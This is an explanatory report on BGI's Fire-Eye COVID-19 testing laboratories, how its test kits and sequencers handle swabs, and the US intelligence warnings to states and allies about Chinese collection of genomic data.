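# BGI's Fire-Eye COVID-19 laboratories and the US intelligence warnings about genomic data

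## What BGI supplied and where it went

BGI Group is a genomics company in Shenzhen, China. During 2020 it sold or donated COVID-19 tests to most countries, and it also supplied some of them with complete testing laboratories, which it named Huo-Yan, or Fire-Eye. US counterintelligence officials warned that this business could help China collect people's genetic data, which BGI denied. Whether the warnings were right depended on what kind of company BGI was and what its equipment could read from a swab.

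### The company

Four scientists founded BGI in 1999 as the Beijing Genomics Institute so that China could join the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read a complete human genome. They volunteered for one percent of the work, according to a profile of the company in The Wire China. The institute soon became part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body, but in 2007 three of the founders broke with the Academy and moved to a former shoe factory in Shenzhen. The state-run China Development Bank lent BGI $1.5 billion in 2010. BGI used part of the loan to buy 128 sequencers, which read the order of the letters in genetic material, from the American company Illumina. In 2013 BGI bought Illumina's largest competitor, Complete Genomics of California, for $118 million, according to the Reuters investigation *COVID opens new doors for China's gene giant* (2020).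 The purchase allowed BGI to build its own sequencers through a unit named MGI.

BGI says that the Chinese government neither owns nor controls it, but the two have close ties. Since 2016 BGI has run the China National GeneBank, a government-funded store of some 20 million plant, animal and human samples, at its headquarters, where Reuters also counted at least four government-designated research laboratories. BGI's parent company is private and, as Bloomberg noted in 2020, had never disclosed its owners in detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later examined the shareholders of BGI Genomics, the unit listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Among the larger holders of its public shares, CSET found eleven state-affiliated investors with about 10 percent of the company, and seven insiders or BGI affiliates with 48 percent. Despite the smaller state holding, CSET concluded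 that state funding, and executives who also held government-related posts, tied the company tightly to the Communist Party and the government.

### What happens to a swab

BGI's COVID-19 business consisted of a PCR test kit, a laboratory built around robots that prepare samples, and, for customers who wanted one, a sequencer. Each processes a swab differently and produces different information.

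A swab carries mucus, some of the patient's own cells and, if the patient is infected, the virus. A PCR test copies and detects chosen stretches of genetic material. BGI's test kit contains four vials, enough for fifty reactions. *Real-Time Fluorescent RT-PCR Kit for Detecting SARS-CoV-2* (2022), BGI Genomics' instruction booklet for American laboratories, describes the procedure. The laboratory first extracts the genetic material from the sample, then mixes a small amount with the kit's chemicals and puts the mixture in a PCR machine. The coronavirus stores its genes as RNA, so for the first twenty minutes an enzyme copies RNA into DNA. The machine then heats and cools the mixture forty times. Each cycle copies two short stretches, if they are present: one from the virus and one from the human gene for β-actin, a protein that cells throughout the body make. Dyes glow as the copies accumulate,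 in one colour for the virus and another for the human gene.

The test is positive if both colours pass a set brightness early enough (by round 37 for the virus and round 35 for the human gene β-actin). It is negative if only the β-actin colour does. If the β-actin colour does not, the test is invalid because the swab may not have collected any of the patient's cells, and the laboratory repeats it.

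The kit detects human genetic material but does not sequence it. The β-actin signal confirms that the tube contains human material, but it cannot distinguish one person from another. A laboratory must also record whose swab it has tested. Those names and results are sensitive, but they are not human genomic data, meaning information read from a person's DNA. The physical sample, however, still contains the patient's cells, and BGI Genomics permits laboratories to keep a specimen at −70°C for up to six months before testing.

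The robots automate extraction, the slow step. The review article *High-throughput and automated screening for COVID-19* describes a comparison in which staff took an hour and 50 minutes to extract 24 samples by hand, while MGI's robot, the MGISP-960, extracted 192 in an hour and eight minutes, about thirteen times the rate. One person could run three of the robots at once and have results four hours after a sample arrived, according to BGI's sales brochure *A Trusted Total Lab Solution for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). The robot only moves liquids, and a PCR machine then reads the samples. That machine need not come from BGI, because the kit also runs on common models from Roche and Applied Biosystems.

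A sequencer does read the letters, and researchers used sequencers in the pandemic to follow mutations in the virus and see which were spreading. What the machine reads from a swab depends on how the laboratory prepares the sample. MGI Tech (2020) described two methods in an account of work at the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm. With targeted sequencing, the laboratory first multiplies the virus's genome, so that the machine reads mostly virus. With metagenomic sequencing, the machine reads whatever genetic material is in the tube, including the patient's and that of the patient's bacteria. MGI's largest model could handle 3,840 targeted samples per run, or 128 metagenomic ones. A laboratory would not choose the metagenomic method to screen a city for infection, but the same machine can do either, which mattered a good deal in the later argument.

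It is less clear how many customers had a sequencer than how many had the robots. When BGI (2020) announced its Australian deal in April, it described the Fire-Eye package as the test kit, the robot and the extraction chemicals, with no sequencer. Reuters found that BGI's marketing offered sequencers as an add-on, and identified at least five countries that had received them with their laboratories. This count is a minimum because it relies on what BGI and the countries chose to announce. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, listed gene sequencers and high-performance servers among the equipment in an inflatable version of the laboratory.

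### From Wuhan to Gabon

Wang Jian, BGI's chairman and co-founder, reached Wuhan on one of the last trains in before the lockdown of January 2020. Construction of a testing laboratory began there on 29 January and took seven days, according to Wang (2020) in China Daily, or five, according to the Shenzhen news site EyeShenzhen (2020). The local high-tech zone provided the site, a subsidiary of a state-owned construction group put up the building, and BGI ran the laboratory, as BGI (2020) announced when trial operation began on 5 February. The laboratory could test 10,000 samples a day at the start and 20,000 by early March. BGI took the name Fire-Eye from the Monkey King of Chinese legend, whose fiery eyes see through disguises.

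BGI then copied the design in other Chinese cities and began to sell it abroad. By the end of June it had laboratories in 16 major Chinese cities, including Wuhan. In April it worked with designers at Tongji University in Shanghai to develop the inflatable version, which folds up and travels as ordinary air freight. Cao (2021), in *BGI's Efforts Fighting Against COVID-19 Pandemic*, a company slide presentation, lists Libreville, the capital of Gabon, as the structure's first site outside China, in May 2020, and others followed that spring in Saudi Arabia, Togo and Kazakhstan. *Could pooled samples method affect SARS-CoV-2 diagnosis accuracy*, a study from Gabon, describes a laboratory with BGI's kits and MGI's robots that handled more than three quarters of the country's tests. The laboratory also used kits from Sansure, one of BGI's Chinese competitors.

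In richer countries, a "laboratory" was often a set of machines in another organization's building. The Karolinska Institute put ten MGI robots into its existing microbiome laboratory. In Australia, the equipment went to eleven sites that two established pathology companies, Sonic and Healius, were setting up. BGI told Reuters that in many cases it neither owned nor operated the laboratories and only provided the equipment.

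This looseness may also affect the totals, all of which come from BGI. In August 2020 the company told Reuters that in six months it had sold 35 million test kits to 180 countries and built 58 laboratories in 18 countries. A month earlier it had reported more than 70 laboratories in over 20 countries, but Zhou and Pei (2020), in *Testing labs expand; benefits are international*, reported that this figure included some that had yet to open. In the latest count, for June 2021, BGI had set up more than 90 laboratories in more than 30 countries and regions (BGI, 2022). The number of countries with kits was still about 180.

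BGI's kits reached about ten times as many countries as its laboratories did in 2020, and about six times as many a year later. The World Health Organization (WHO) probably accounts for much of the difference. According to Cao, it bought BGI's kits and donated them to 133 countries, 44 of them in Africa. A health ministry that already had PCR machines needed only the kits. In 2020, BGI's presence in most of the countries it reached consisted of consumable kits that local staff used on local equipment.

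BGI hoped for more than that. Cao's slide on the WHO project includes the headings "New Business Opportunities" and "Establish Government Relations". In *What is "Huo-Yan"*, a page for prospective customers, BGI planned for the laboratories to move on after the epidemic to mass testing in reproductive health, infectious disease and cancer, as a "new infrastructure for public health".

### How the deals came about

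The Mammoth Foundation, a charity that BGI had set up with other organisations a few months before the pandemic, donated some of the tests and laboratories. By mid-2020, its gifts of BGI laboratory equipment had reached at least ten countries, by Reuters' count. It also donated kits to nearly 40 countries and organisations. Chinese companies gave Serbia two laboratories, and the Asian Development Bank backed others in Sri Lanka and the Philippines.

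Chinese diplomats promoted the donations and sometimes the sales. The government of Solomon Islands told Reuters that the Chinese embassy had given it a cheque for $300,000 and advised it to buy tests and laboratory equipment from BGI. In Australia the buyer was a private charity, the mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation, which worked with the federal government on a deal for 10 million tests that The Wire China valued at $210 million. China's consul-general in Melbourne still spoke at the press conference. Customers therefore could not easily keep a purchase from BGI separate from their relations with China. This doesn't show that Beijing directed the sales, because many countries' embassies help their exporters and governments had their own reasons to buy during an epidemic.

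The largest deal for which BGI published terms was with Saudi Arabia. It followed a telephone call between King Salman and President Xi Jinping, and the Saudi side presented the deal as proof of the two countries' long-standing ties. *China's BGI Signs USD265 Million Deal to Supply Saudi Arabia* (Xu, 2020) reported that BGI agreed to supply nine million tests, help build six laboratories and send 500 specialists to train Saudi staff, all within eight months, for $265 million. The price was about two thirds of BGI Genomics' 2019 revenue. Together, the six laboratories were to handle 50,000 samples a day. BGI also gave the Saudi health authorities a sequencing platform to track variants of the virus, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a Chinese state news service.

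In the United Arab Emirates, BGI worked with G42, an artificial intelligence and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi. The two had become partners in December 2019, when the emirate's health department announced a programme to sequence the population's genomes. When the virus arrived, they built a testing laboratory in 14 days and announced it on 31 March 2020. G42 said the laboratory could run tens of thousands of PCR tests a day and was the first of its size to operate outside China. The partners also planned to add high-throughput sequencing to watch for mutations and detect new pathogens. Abu Dhabi is the clearest case of one partnership combining COVID-19 testing with human genome work, although the genome programme came first and was not a response to the pandemic.

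Israel also sought BGI's help to run 20,000 tests a day. Officials and partners in several of these countries made their own arrangements about who could see the data.

### Why governments said yes

BGI Genomics' net profit for the first half of 2020 rose by 734 percent, to 1.65 billion yuan ($239 million), and COVID-19 products and services brought in nearly 73 percent of revenue, according to Caixin Global's *Gene Giant BGI Profit Jumps Seven-Fold on Virus-Testing Surge* (2020). Revenue for the whole year tripled to 8.4 billion yuan, and for the first time more than 60 percent of it came from abroad. Profit fell by 31 percent in 2021 as more competitors entered the market and test prices dropped, according to EqualOcean's *China Gene Giant BGI Posts 31% Decrease in 2021 Net Profit*.

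Before that later glut, tests were scarce in the spring of 2020 because demand rose everywhere at once. Other Chinese makers did as well out of the shortage as BGI; Sansure's profit rose by more than 6,500 percent, from a low base, according to Caixin Global's *China's Covid Test Makers See 6,500% Profit Gains, But Can It Last* (2021). BGI had the further advantage of being able to send kits, robots to process them, and technicians who had already done the job in Wuhan, all together. Its factories could produce kits for two million reactions a day. Its test had emergency authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration and approvals in Europe, Japan and Australia. The Australian sites were nearly ready after three weeks, and BGI expected them to add 54,000 tests a day, more than tripling the country's capacity.

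The US was already warning its allies in the Middle East about BGI by that May, but Bloomberg reported at the time that it had little to offer them instead. "China has seized the moment," said Jonathan Fulton, a specialist in China-Gulf relations at Zayed University in Abu Dhabi. A minister with no other supplier had little choice but to accept BGI's fast supply despite a possible data problem. American states were also short of tests that spring, and BGI approached about a dozen of them.

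## The offers to US states and the federal warnings

The earliest known offer went to Washington, the site of the first major coronavirus outbreak in the United States. In early March 2020, BGI wrote to the state's governor, Jay Inslee, and proposed to build testing laboratories and help run them, according to Fordham IPLJ's *China's Efforts to Acquire Americans' DNA and Other Biometric Data* (2021). CBS News' *China's push to control Americans' health care future*, the transcript of a *60 Minutes* broadcast ten months later, quotes BGI's offer to "provide technical expertise" and "high throughput sequencers", and to "make additional donations".

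The deal went beyond testing because it included sequencers, which a state did not need if it only wanted to find infected people.

States had good reason to consider BGI's offers, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had botched its first attempt to mass-produce a test and laboratories had little to work with. Edward You, an FBI agent who monitored biological threats from a liaison post at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), included a news report of that failure in a March talk to the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS. *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy*, his slide deck for the talk, consists mostly of headlines. Several concern BGI: its coronavirus test had won approval in China and Europe, it had put up the Wuhan laboratory in days, and it had agreed in 2015 to develop data storage with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications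 company. None of the headlines mentions an offer to an American state.

The agent was blunter when he spoke, telling the committee that government agencies should be wary of doing business with BGI, which he said had a history of misusing personal data. His warning is the earliest from that spring with a known date, and he gave it to a committee of federal advisers that included no state officials deciding on a contract. The Wall Street Journal reported his remarks in a January 2021 investigation, available from Fox Business as *Chinese coronavirus tests pushed by US agencies despite security warnings*.

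### California

California received at least two pitches. One came through Marty Edelman, a New York property lawyer with close ties to the Abu Dhabi government. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, was BGI's testing partner. In early April Edelman contacted Governor Gavin Newsom's office, which put him in touch with Bob Kocher, a doctor and investor on the state's COVID-19 task force. Kocher told the Journal that he listened to the pitch for BGI's machines and said, "We don't need them." By his account, Edelman then shouted at him, called him and his colleagues idiots and threatened to complain to the governor. A G42 spokesman denied that Edelman had said anything negative or taken part in any loud conversation, and said that G42 had tried in March to help California with test kits.

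Kocher forwarded the pitch to the White House. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations, the service's criminal and counterintelligence branch, replied with a warning that the equipment could be a security risk.

BGI made the other pitch under its own name. The Wire China quotes its proposal to California officials for "the world's largest Covid-19 testing facility", to be set up as a public-private partnership. The company said it could start testing in less than two weeks by working with the state's existing laboratories. Advisers to the state cautioned against accepting because of BGI's links to China. They relied partly on an unclassified US intelligence brief dated 10 April, which the Washington Post later described. Its key sentence warned that Chinese influence over "CGI" "could provide China with access to the sensitive medical data of patients" who used the company's tests.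 CGI was BGI's American subsidiary, probably Complete Genomics. The brief concerned medical data in general and described a possibility; the quoted sentence does not allege that BGI had passed on any data.

BGI later denied making any such proposals. A spokesperson told the Journal that the company "has never proposed or established any clinical laboratories" for sequencing or COVID-19 testing in the United States, and had sold only its authorised tests there. The Journal reported that a representative of a BGI partner had proposed the laboratories in Nevada and California. That fits Edelman's calls, but not the letter to Washington or the California document quoted by The Wire China, in which BGI itself makes the proposal. Taken at face value, BGI's denial is hard to reconcile with these two documents. BGI may have meant that it had never offered to own or operate a laboratory, since elsewhere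 it often only supplied equipment to local organisations. Its claim about sales is also hard to reconcile with the Journal's finding that it had sold testing equipment to private American laboratories.

### Nevada

Nevada initiated contact through Jim Murren, a former chief executive of the casino operator MGM Resorts who headed the state's COVID-19 task force. Murren was looking for testing capacity when he read about the "pop-up labs" that BGI and G42 were building, and he called Edelman to ask whether Abu Dhabi could help. In late March he forwarded to the governor's office an email in which G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, offered the company's services.

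The first proposal was for a complete high-capacity laboratory like the one BGI and G42 had just opened in Abu Dhabi. Murren told the head of a local health-care chain that the emirate would provide much of the capital and fly everything in at its own expense. The reason, he said, was that Abu Dhabi "wants to prove the deployment in Las Vegas" before taking it to other states and countries. He described the offer to the governor's office as partly a public service and partly a future investment opportunity for the Emiratis. In April the United Arab Emirates announced that it wanted to give Nevada test kits worth an estimated $20 million.

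Days later the federal government warned Nevada against using G42's tests. The Associated Press' *US warned Nevada not to use Chinese COVID tests from UAE*, published in October 2020, draws on emails that the agency obtained from the governor's office through a public records request. These emails are the fullest record of any of the warnings. On 20 April William Puff, the Department of Homeland Security's regional attaché at the US embassy in Abu Dhabi, wrote to Nevada officials that the embassy was concerned about patient privacy and about G42's relationship with BGI and the Chinese government. He also wrote that G42's tests were "closer to 60% accurate" than the 90 percent the company claimed, but gave no evidence for the figure. He passed on the State Department's guidance that "we should decline testing from G42."

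The governor's chief of staff, Michelle White, wrote the same day to University Medical Center, the hospital that had received the supplies. Citing what Homeland Security had told her, she "highly" recommended that it "discontinue these tests and any usage of testing equipment immediately". No other state has released a comparable exchange that names a federal official, gives a date and includes an instruction issued within hours.

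BGI told the Associated Press that it had never been in direct contact with Nevada and that G42 had made the donation without its knowledge. Three months later, it told the Journal that it was aware of G42's approaches but had played no part in them. The two statements are consistent if BGI learned of the approaches afterwards. The emails that the Associated Press quoted do not show BGI dealing directly with the state.

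### How many states

The published counts of states differ because CBS News counted proposals for laboratories, while the Journal also counted offers of tests. CBS News reported proposals to Washington and "more than five other states", including New York and California. A CBS News preview, *U.S. intelligence officials say Chinese government is collecting Americans' DNA*, put the total at "at least six". The Journal contacted all 50 state health departments, and at least 11 said that BGI or people trying to distribute its products had offered them BGI's tests or laboratories that could be set up quickly.

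CBS and the Journal together name fourteen states. For most of them, it is not public whether the offer was a laboratory or kits, and some of the contacts were slight. Lobbyists in Ohio, Rhode Island and Massachusetts passed BGI's pitches to one another without interesting their state governments. In Arkansas, the George H.W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations helped BGI reach the governor, Asa Hutchinson. The foundation's chief operating officer said it was answering a request from the governor's office and had not known of any concerns about BGI. The "at least 11" figure is therefore a poor measure of how many Fire-Eye laboratories were offered, though it fairly reflects how widely people were selling BGI's products.

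### The May notice

Earlier warnings had gone to particular officials, mostly in private. In May 2020 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), the part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that coordinates defence against foreign spying, issued a notice to a wider audience. The Associated Press describes it as a warning to state health officials about "potential threats posed by foreign powers in connection with COVID tests", while Reuters describes it as practical tips for health services. William Evanina, then the centre's director, later said that it had gone to hospitals, associations and clinics and was meant for every American. CBS broadcast this line from the warning: "Foreign powers can collect, store and exploit biometric information from covid tests."

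The notice did not name BGI, but it linked to a news report that Clalit, Israel's largest health fund, had refused to work with the company. Anyone who followed the link would have had little doubt which foreign supplier the NCSC meant. By early June, officials were more open. Evanina spoke publicly about his concerns over Chinese firms that must share information with their government, and Axios (2020) reported that US officials were particularly focused on BGI. Dean Boyd, the centre's spokesman, told Axios that the bulletin was meant to protect patient data, not to discourage testing.

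That reassurance pointed to a tension between the government's need for as many people as possible to take tests and the NCSC's warnings to the organisations that ran them about where some of the tests came from.

### Other agencies hand out the kits

While counterintelligence officials were trying to keep BGI out, the Food and Drug Administration gave the company's American subsidiary emergency authorisation for its COVID-19 test, so any suitable laboratory in the country could lawfully use it. BGI cited the authorisation in its replies to critics.

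Abu Dhabi also sent BGI testing equipment to federal agencies, according to documents the Journal obtained. The head of the infectious-disease programme at HHS then offered BGI kits to New Mexico, which declined them, and a senior official of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also offered tests to states. Both agencies said they had not bought the equipment directly from BGI. An aide to the HHS official wrote in an email that the kits had been "received from the UAE", while an HHS spokeswoman said nobody there knew how the department had got them. Edward You had his liaison post at HHS and had warned its advisers about BGI in March.

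On 28 January 2021, after the Journal published its findings, Republican senators Grassley and Rubio (2021) asked the HHS inspector general to extend an existing audit of genetic-testing payments to cover the department's handling of BGI during the pandemic. They called it "unacceptable" that no safeguard had stopped HHS from promoting the company's products. They also wrote that HHS had been unaware of the kits' Chinese origin, a slightly stronger claim than the spokeswoman's statement that nobody knew how the kits had arrived.

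Officials distinguished between BGI's test kits and its laboratories, so the contradiction was smaller than it looks. Intelligence officials told the Journal that the kits HHS and FEMA had promoted did not carry the same risk as BGI's sequencers, though they feared BGI would use the kits to win a bigger role in American laboratories. NPR similarly reported in February 2021, in a story carried by KPBS as *China Wants Your Data*, that officials mainly wanted to prevent full-service laboratories and did not regard the kits as a serious risk.

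But the government did not apply that position consistently either. Puff told Nevada to decline G42's tests altogether, and the US embassy in Abu Dhabi refused an Emirati offer to test its diplomats for free. The embassy did not publicize its refusal, and the State Department did not warn the approximately 75,000 Americans living in the Emirates, where BGI's tests were widely used. The department told the Associated Press that it did not consider the tests "a threat to safety". In April 2020, one federal department could have offered a state health official BGI kits while another advised the official to refuse them.

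### The broadcast and the fact sheet

Most Americans who heard of the offers probably did so from *60 Minutes*. On 31 January 2021 the CBS programme ran a 14-minute segment by Jon Wertheim, *How China is racing to collect Americans' DNA*. It opened with the letter to Washington and presented BGI's offers as part of a Chinese campaign to gather health data. The main interviewee was Evanina, who had left the NCSC eleven days earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Chinese biotech firm trying to collect Americans' DNA data, US officials say*. He suspected that the laboratories were what the programme called "modern-day Trojan horses". BGI declined an interview, but in a statement it called the idea that its US activities had compromised Americans' genomic data "groundless". The parts of the statement that CBS quoted do not address the letter.

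The segment was more careful than its title. Wertheim reported that Evanina himself said it was unclear whether BGI or any other tester would get DNA from nasal swabs. Some later coverage was less cautious. NPR's report three weeks afterwards began by saying that BGI would "likely gain access to the DNA of those tested", without explaining how. People with no sympathy for DNA databases also criticised the segment's presentation. *Commercial DNA, and the China Card*, a Biopolitical Times post from the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on the ethics of genetics, called the programme's style "bombastic".

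The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) followed with a five-page fact sheet, *China's Collection of Genomic and Other Healthcare Data from America* (2021). It was released on a Monday, according to The Hill's *Intel agency warns of threats from China collecting sensitive US health data*, which was probably the day after the broadcast. The fact sheet names BGI repeatedly, unlike the notice of the previous May. Most of it concerns other routes to American data, such as investment in US companies, research partnerships and hacking. It covers the pandemic offers briefly, stating that Chinese companies had made "aggressive pitches to U.S. states" but that there was "no evidence" that they had managed to establish COVID-19 laboratories in the country. It cites BGI's own figures, by way of Reuters, for the scale of the company's business abroad.

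That finding covers only laboratories, but CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, took it to mean that apparently no state had adopted the kits. Nevada had used some of the donated supplies, but Mike Orlando, who succeeded Evanina as head of the centre, told NPR that officials had asked states "not to take these tests" and that "as far as I know, they all turned them down".

A year later, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Protecting Personal Health Data from Foreign Exploitation* (2022) warned more generally that foreign companies were contracting with American organisations to provide diagnostic tests, that some of these tests involved collecting DNA, and that foreign laws could compel some of the companies to share the results.

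### Whether the warnings stopped the deals

*60 Minutes* reported that "after federal officials warned against partnering with BGI, each state said no", which implies that the states refused because of the warnings. That may be true of some states, but the California and Nevada cases are more complicated.

In California, Kocher turned Edelman down by telephone because the state did not need the machines. He sent the pitch to the White House and received the Air Force investigators' warning only afterwards, so the warning cannot explain his answer. BGI's own proposal is better evidence that the warnings had an effect, because the advisers who opposed it had the 10 April brief. Even then, according to the Associated Press's summary of the Post's reporting, fear for patients' data was part of the reason, and Kocher's answer suggests that lack of need may have been another.

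The Nevada emails are the best evidence that a warning changed what officials did. White wrote to the hospital on the day Puff's message arrived and gave Homeland Security's information as her reason. It is harder to tell how much difference her instruction made. The hospital's spokesman, Scott Kerbs, said it had not used the 250,000 donated analysis kits because they were "not compliant with UMC's laboratory technology". If so, they would have gone unused even without a warning. His explanation is slightly odd, since White had asked the hospital to "discontinue" the tests, as if she believed they were in use. Kerbs did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the warnings.

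The hospital did use 20,000 collection kits, made up of swabs and sample storage tubes. Kerbs said they had helped when such materials were scarce. It is not public whether the hospital used them before or after 20 April. The machines never came, and Murren argued that with swabs alone "there was no capacity for anyone to do anything that would be nefarious". He said state health officials had decided they would rather build their own high-capacity laboratory. They may have decided this because of the warning, but a state that could wait also had ordinary reasons to want control of its own testing.

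Less is known about the other states. Officials in Washington state were suspicious of BGI's connections to the Chinese government, according to CBS, but the programme did not report when the state refused or which federal warning had reached it. New Mexico turned down kits that a federal official had offered. Indiana, Kansas, North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania bought nothing, and none has published its reasons. The NCSC's notice came too late to explain any refusal in March or April, though private warnings like Puff's could have reached other governors earlier.

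## What US officials feared and what BGI and others answered

William Evanina told CBS News that the laboratories mattered because they gave BGI a foothold, letting it bring in its equipment, start mining data and "set up shop in your neighborhood". He was unsure whether the swabs would yield anyone's DNA, but the concerns of the officials behind these warnings did not depend on that.

The foothold argument has several steps. Large and varied collections of human genomic data are valuable to drug makers and may be useful to spies. The Chinese government gathers such data abroad and restricts its export from China. Chinese companies must help the country's intelligence services, and BGI has close ties to the state. A laboratory that a health ministry buys in an emergency will probably outlast the emergency, and the ministry will want to use it for other work, including tests that do read patients'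 DNA. By then the supplier will be hard to replace. A government should therefore refuse the laboratory even if the COVID-19 test is harmless.

BGI's plans for its laboratories after the epidemic support the part of the US officials' argument about how the laboratories might be used later. But any equipment supplier hopes for repeat business, and a Swiss company with the same sales plan would not have alarmed the officials. Their argument therefore depends on what the Chinese state wants and what it can make BGI do.

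In 2020 a US official summed up these fears to Bloomberg by calling BGI the "Huawei of genomics". Washington was then trying to keep Huawei out of its allies' telephone networks. CSET's *China Biotechnology and BGI* makes the same comparison, arguing that the Communist Party backs BGI as a national champion with a "playbook it honed with Huawei". The comparison is reasonable as a description of industrial policy, given BGI's state loan and low prices, but it describes the security risk less well. Telephone users' traffic constantly passes through the network supplier's equipment, while a robot that moves liquids between tubes never handles a genome as data. A sequencer does, so it is closer to the Huawei case.

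The comparison to Huawei has also been applied to more than one company. In 2021 a federal commission on artificial intelligence warned against being surprised by "the biotechnology equivalent of Huawei". The Wire China took this to mean BGI, but the full sentence, quoted in NTD's *US Urged to Boost AI Weapons to Counter China's Rise*, names no company. By 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was comparing Huawei to WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that helps others develop and make drugs.

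### A one-way street

The premise about China's treatment of genetic data is the best supported. Yves Moreau, a geneticist at the University of Leuven, described the rules in his *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), written for a body that advises Congress. A 2019 regulation treats human genetic data as a national strategic asset and requires a licence from the science ministry to send data or samples abroad. The ministry grants few licences, and Moreau believes that almost no genetic data leaves China without one. The authorities also enforce the rules against Chinese companies. They penalised BGI in 2018, which suggests that the company does not always do what Beijing wants and that Beijing can punish it when it does not.

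Edward You of the FBI called the arrangement "a one-way street". The commission that Moreau addressed had likewise complained in *U.S.-China Links in Healthcare* (2020) that China kept foreigners out of its own health sector while it drew talent, technology and data from the open American one.

Chinese companies already had access to Americans' genetic samples before the pandemic. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a 2019 report found at least 15 Chinese companies licensed to carry out genetic tests or sequence whole genomes for American patients. American hospitals and universities also sent samples to Chinese firms because they were cheap; in February 2020 BGI said it could sequence a human genome for $100. These services produce human genomic data directly, sometimes with a medical history attached, while a COVID-19 swab is a roundabout way to get a genome.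 The officials' case is therefore stronger as a warning about BGI gaining a foothold than about the test itself.

Evanina described a risk, but in one place the centre's fact sheet describes something that has happened. It repeats a statement by the congressional advisers that the COVID-19 laboratories "have been providing Chinese researchers with access to healthcare data" from around the world, and gives no example.

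### What Chinese law can demand

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep what they know about it secret. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center concluded that Chinese companies must share the data they collect and have no way to refuse. Axios' *Codebook* (2020) also cited a 2015 law that requires companies to help safeguard national security.

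A legal analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, supports much of this reading. It found signs that the drafters wanted to move from "defense" to "offense" by creating positive duties to provide "access, cooperation, or support" for intelligence gathering. But a general duty to cooperate is not a specific rule that a company must hand over a foreign patient's file. The officials infer that requirement from the general duty and from their view that no Chinese company could successfully object.

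As evidence, Moreau notes that several heads of large Chinese companies, including Jack Ma of Alibaba, have disappeared from public view for long periods. He argues that BGI's managers could have much more to fear from the Chinese state than from a foreign court enforcing a privacy contract. If he is right, the exact reach of Article 7 matters less than the lawyers suggest.

BGI's first reply was that the government neither owns nor controls it. This does not address the legal concern, because Article 7 also applies to private companies. Evanina made the point more crudely, saying, "There's no such thing as a private company in the Communist Party of China."

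BGI's other reply, that it does not hold the patient data, is much better, because no law can make a company hand over files it does not have. Ning Li, a vice president of BGI, told Bloomberg that customers would run the new laboratories, manage the samples and control access to patient data, and that the equipment "has no ability to collect personal data". A BGI spokesperson told Axios that, across all its COVID-19 laboratories, BGI "does not receive, process or manage patient data". But a duty to provide access or support could in principle extend to a technician who services a customer's machines, and the reply does not cover the later, more intimate tests that BGI hoped to sell.

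BGI's privacy policy gives only limited protection to the data the company does hold. According to The Wire China, BGI promised in the policy not to share genetic data with third parties, with exceptions that included when this was "directly relevant to public security" or provided for by applicable laws. A Chinese intelligence request could fit either exception.

China's foreign ministry called the American charge "a purely groundless accusation, a thief calling the other a thief", and accused Washington of stealing private information from its own people and from foreigners. It also told Bloomberg that Chinese authorities had published a policy forbidding the use of personal data collected for epidemic control for any other purpose. The ministry did not explain whether the policy covered foreign patients tested abroad, or who would enforce it against an intelligence agency.

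### Blackmail and targeting

Officials alleged three different harms, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The most personal was blackmail. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center argued that China could combine genomes and health records with the personal details it had already stolen, find a diplomat or executive with an embarrassing addiction and large debts, and use both as leverage. The center said China could do the same to a dissident living abroad. According to Bloomberg, the US also warned its Middle Eastern partners that Beijing might pass what it learned to Iran.

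The thefts are well documented. The centre listed breaches attributed to China that included about 21 million US government personnel records and data on some 78 million people from the health insurer Anthem. Evanina cited an estimate that China had stolen the personal data of 80 percent of American adults. But this also weakens the case against the laboratories, because if China already had so much data, it is unclear what a genome would add.

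Genomic data is probably not much use for blackmail yet. A leak cannot be undone, because a genome is permanent and researchers can sometimes trace one to a person without a name attached. But Moreau wrote that scientists can predict only some medical and physical traits, to varying degrees, and do not know which will become highly predictable. He regards leaked medical records as potentially "a much more concrete risk". A blackmailer could use a psychiatrist's notes today, but a genetic variant that slightly raises the odds of addiction embarrasses nobody. NTD's *US Report* describes a study that imagined spies someday searching for genetic markers of loyalty or susceptibility to flattery. The ordinary records of a COVID-19 laboratory, which contain names and infection results, are of little use for blackmail.

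The AI commission raised the more extreme possibility of a pathogen engineered to attack people with a particular genetic profile. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, told Reuters in 2021 that such weapons were not technically feasible, although Chinese military research could be applied to them. The same year, Moreau told The Wire China that such weapons were "a bit beyond the edge of current technology but not very far".

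### "Biggest data set wins"

Edward You was more worried about medicine. He told CBS News that China was building a huge genetic database at home and adding data from around the world, and that with sufficiently advanced AI, China would be "off to the races". He said Americans might then depend on China for drugs and vaccines as they had for masks. He agreed when the interviewer asked whether he meant that the biggest data set wins.

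In the programme's example, 10,000 DNA samples might reveal the genetic markers for breast cancer, but 10 million would improve the chances dramatically. This is statistically sound, up to a point. Suppose that 10 percent of healthy women carry a certain variant, and 10.5 percent of women with breast cancer do. In a study with 5,000 women in each group, the standard error of the measured difference (the typical size of a chance error) would be about 0.6 percentage points. That is larger than the difference, so the study would probably miss it. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a thousand times as many women would cut it about 32-fold, to roughly 0.02 points, and the half-point difference would be unmistakable.

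The calculation assumes that somebody knows which women had cancer. Ten million genomes without health records would show how common the variant is, but not what it does. To find a cancer gene, a COVID-19 laboratory that sequenced every swab would still need to match each person's sample to their hospital records. Adding more people also helps less as the sample grows, because each halving of the error takes four times as many people.

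Variety is a better reason than size for wanting foreign data. A variant that is rare in China may be common elsewhere, and more Chinese samples are a poor substitute for samples from the people who carry it. Edward You did speak of the "largest, most diverse data set", which is more defensible than the slogan he then accepted.

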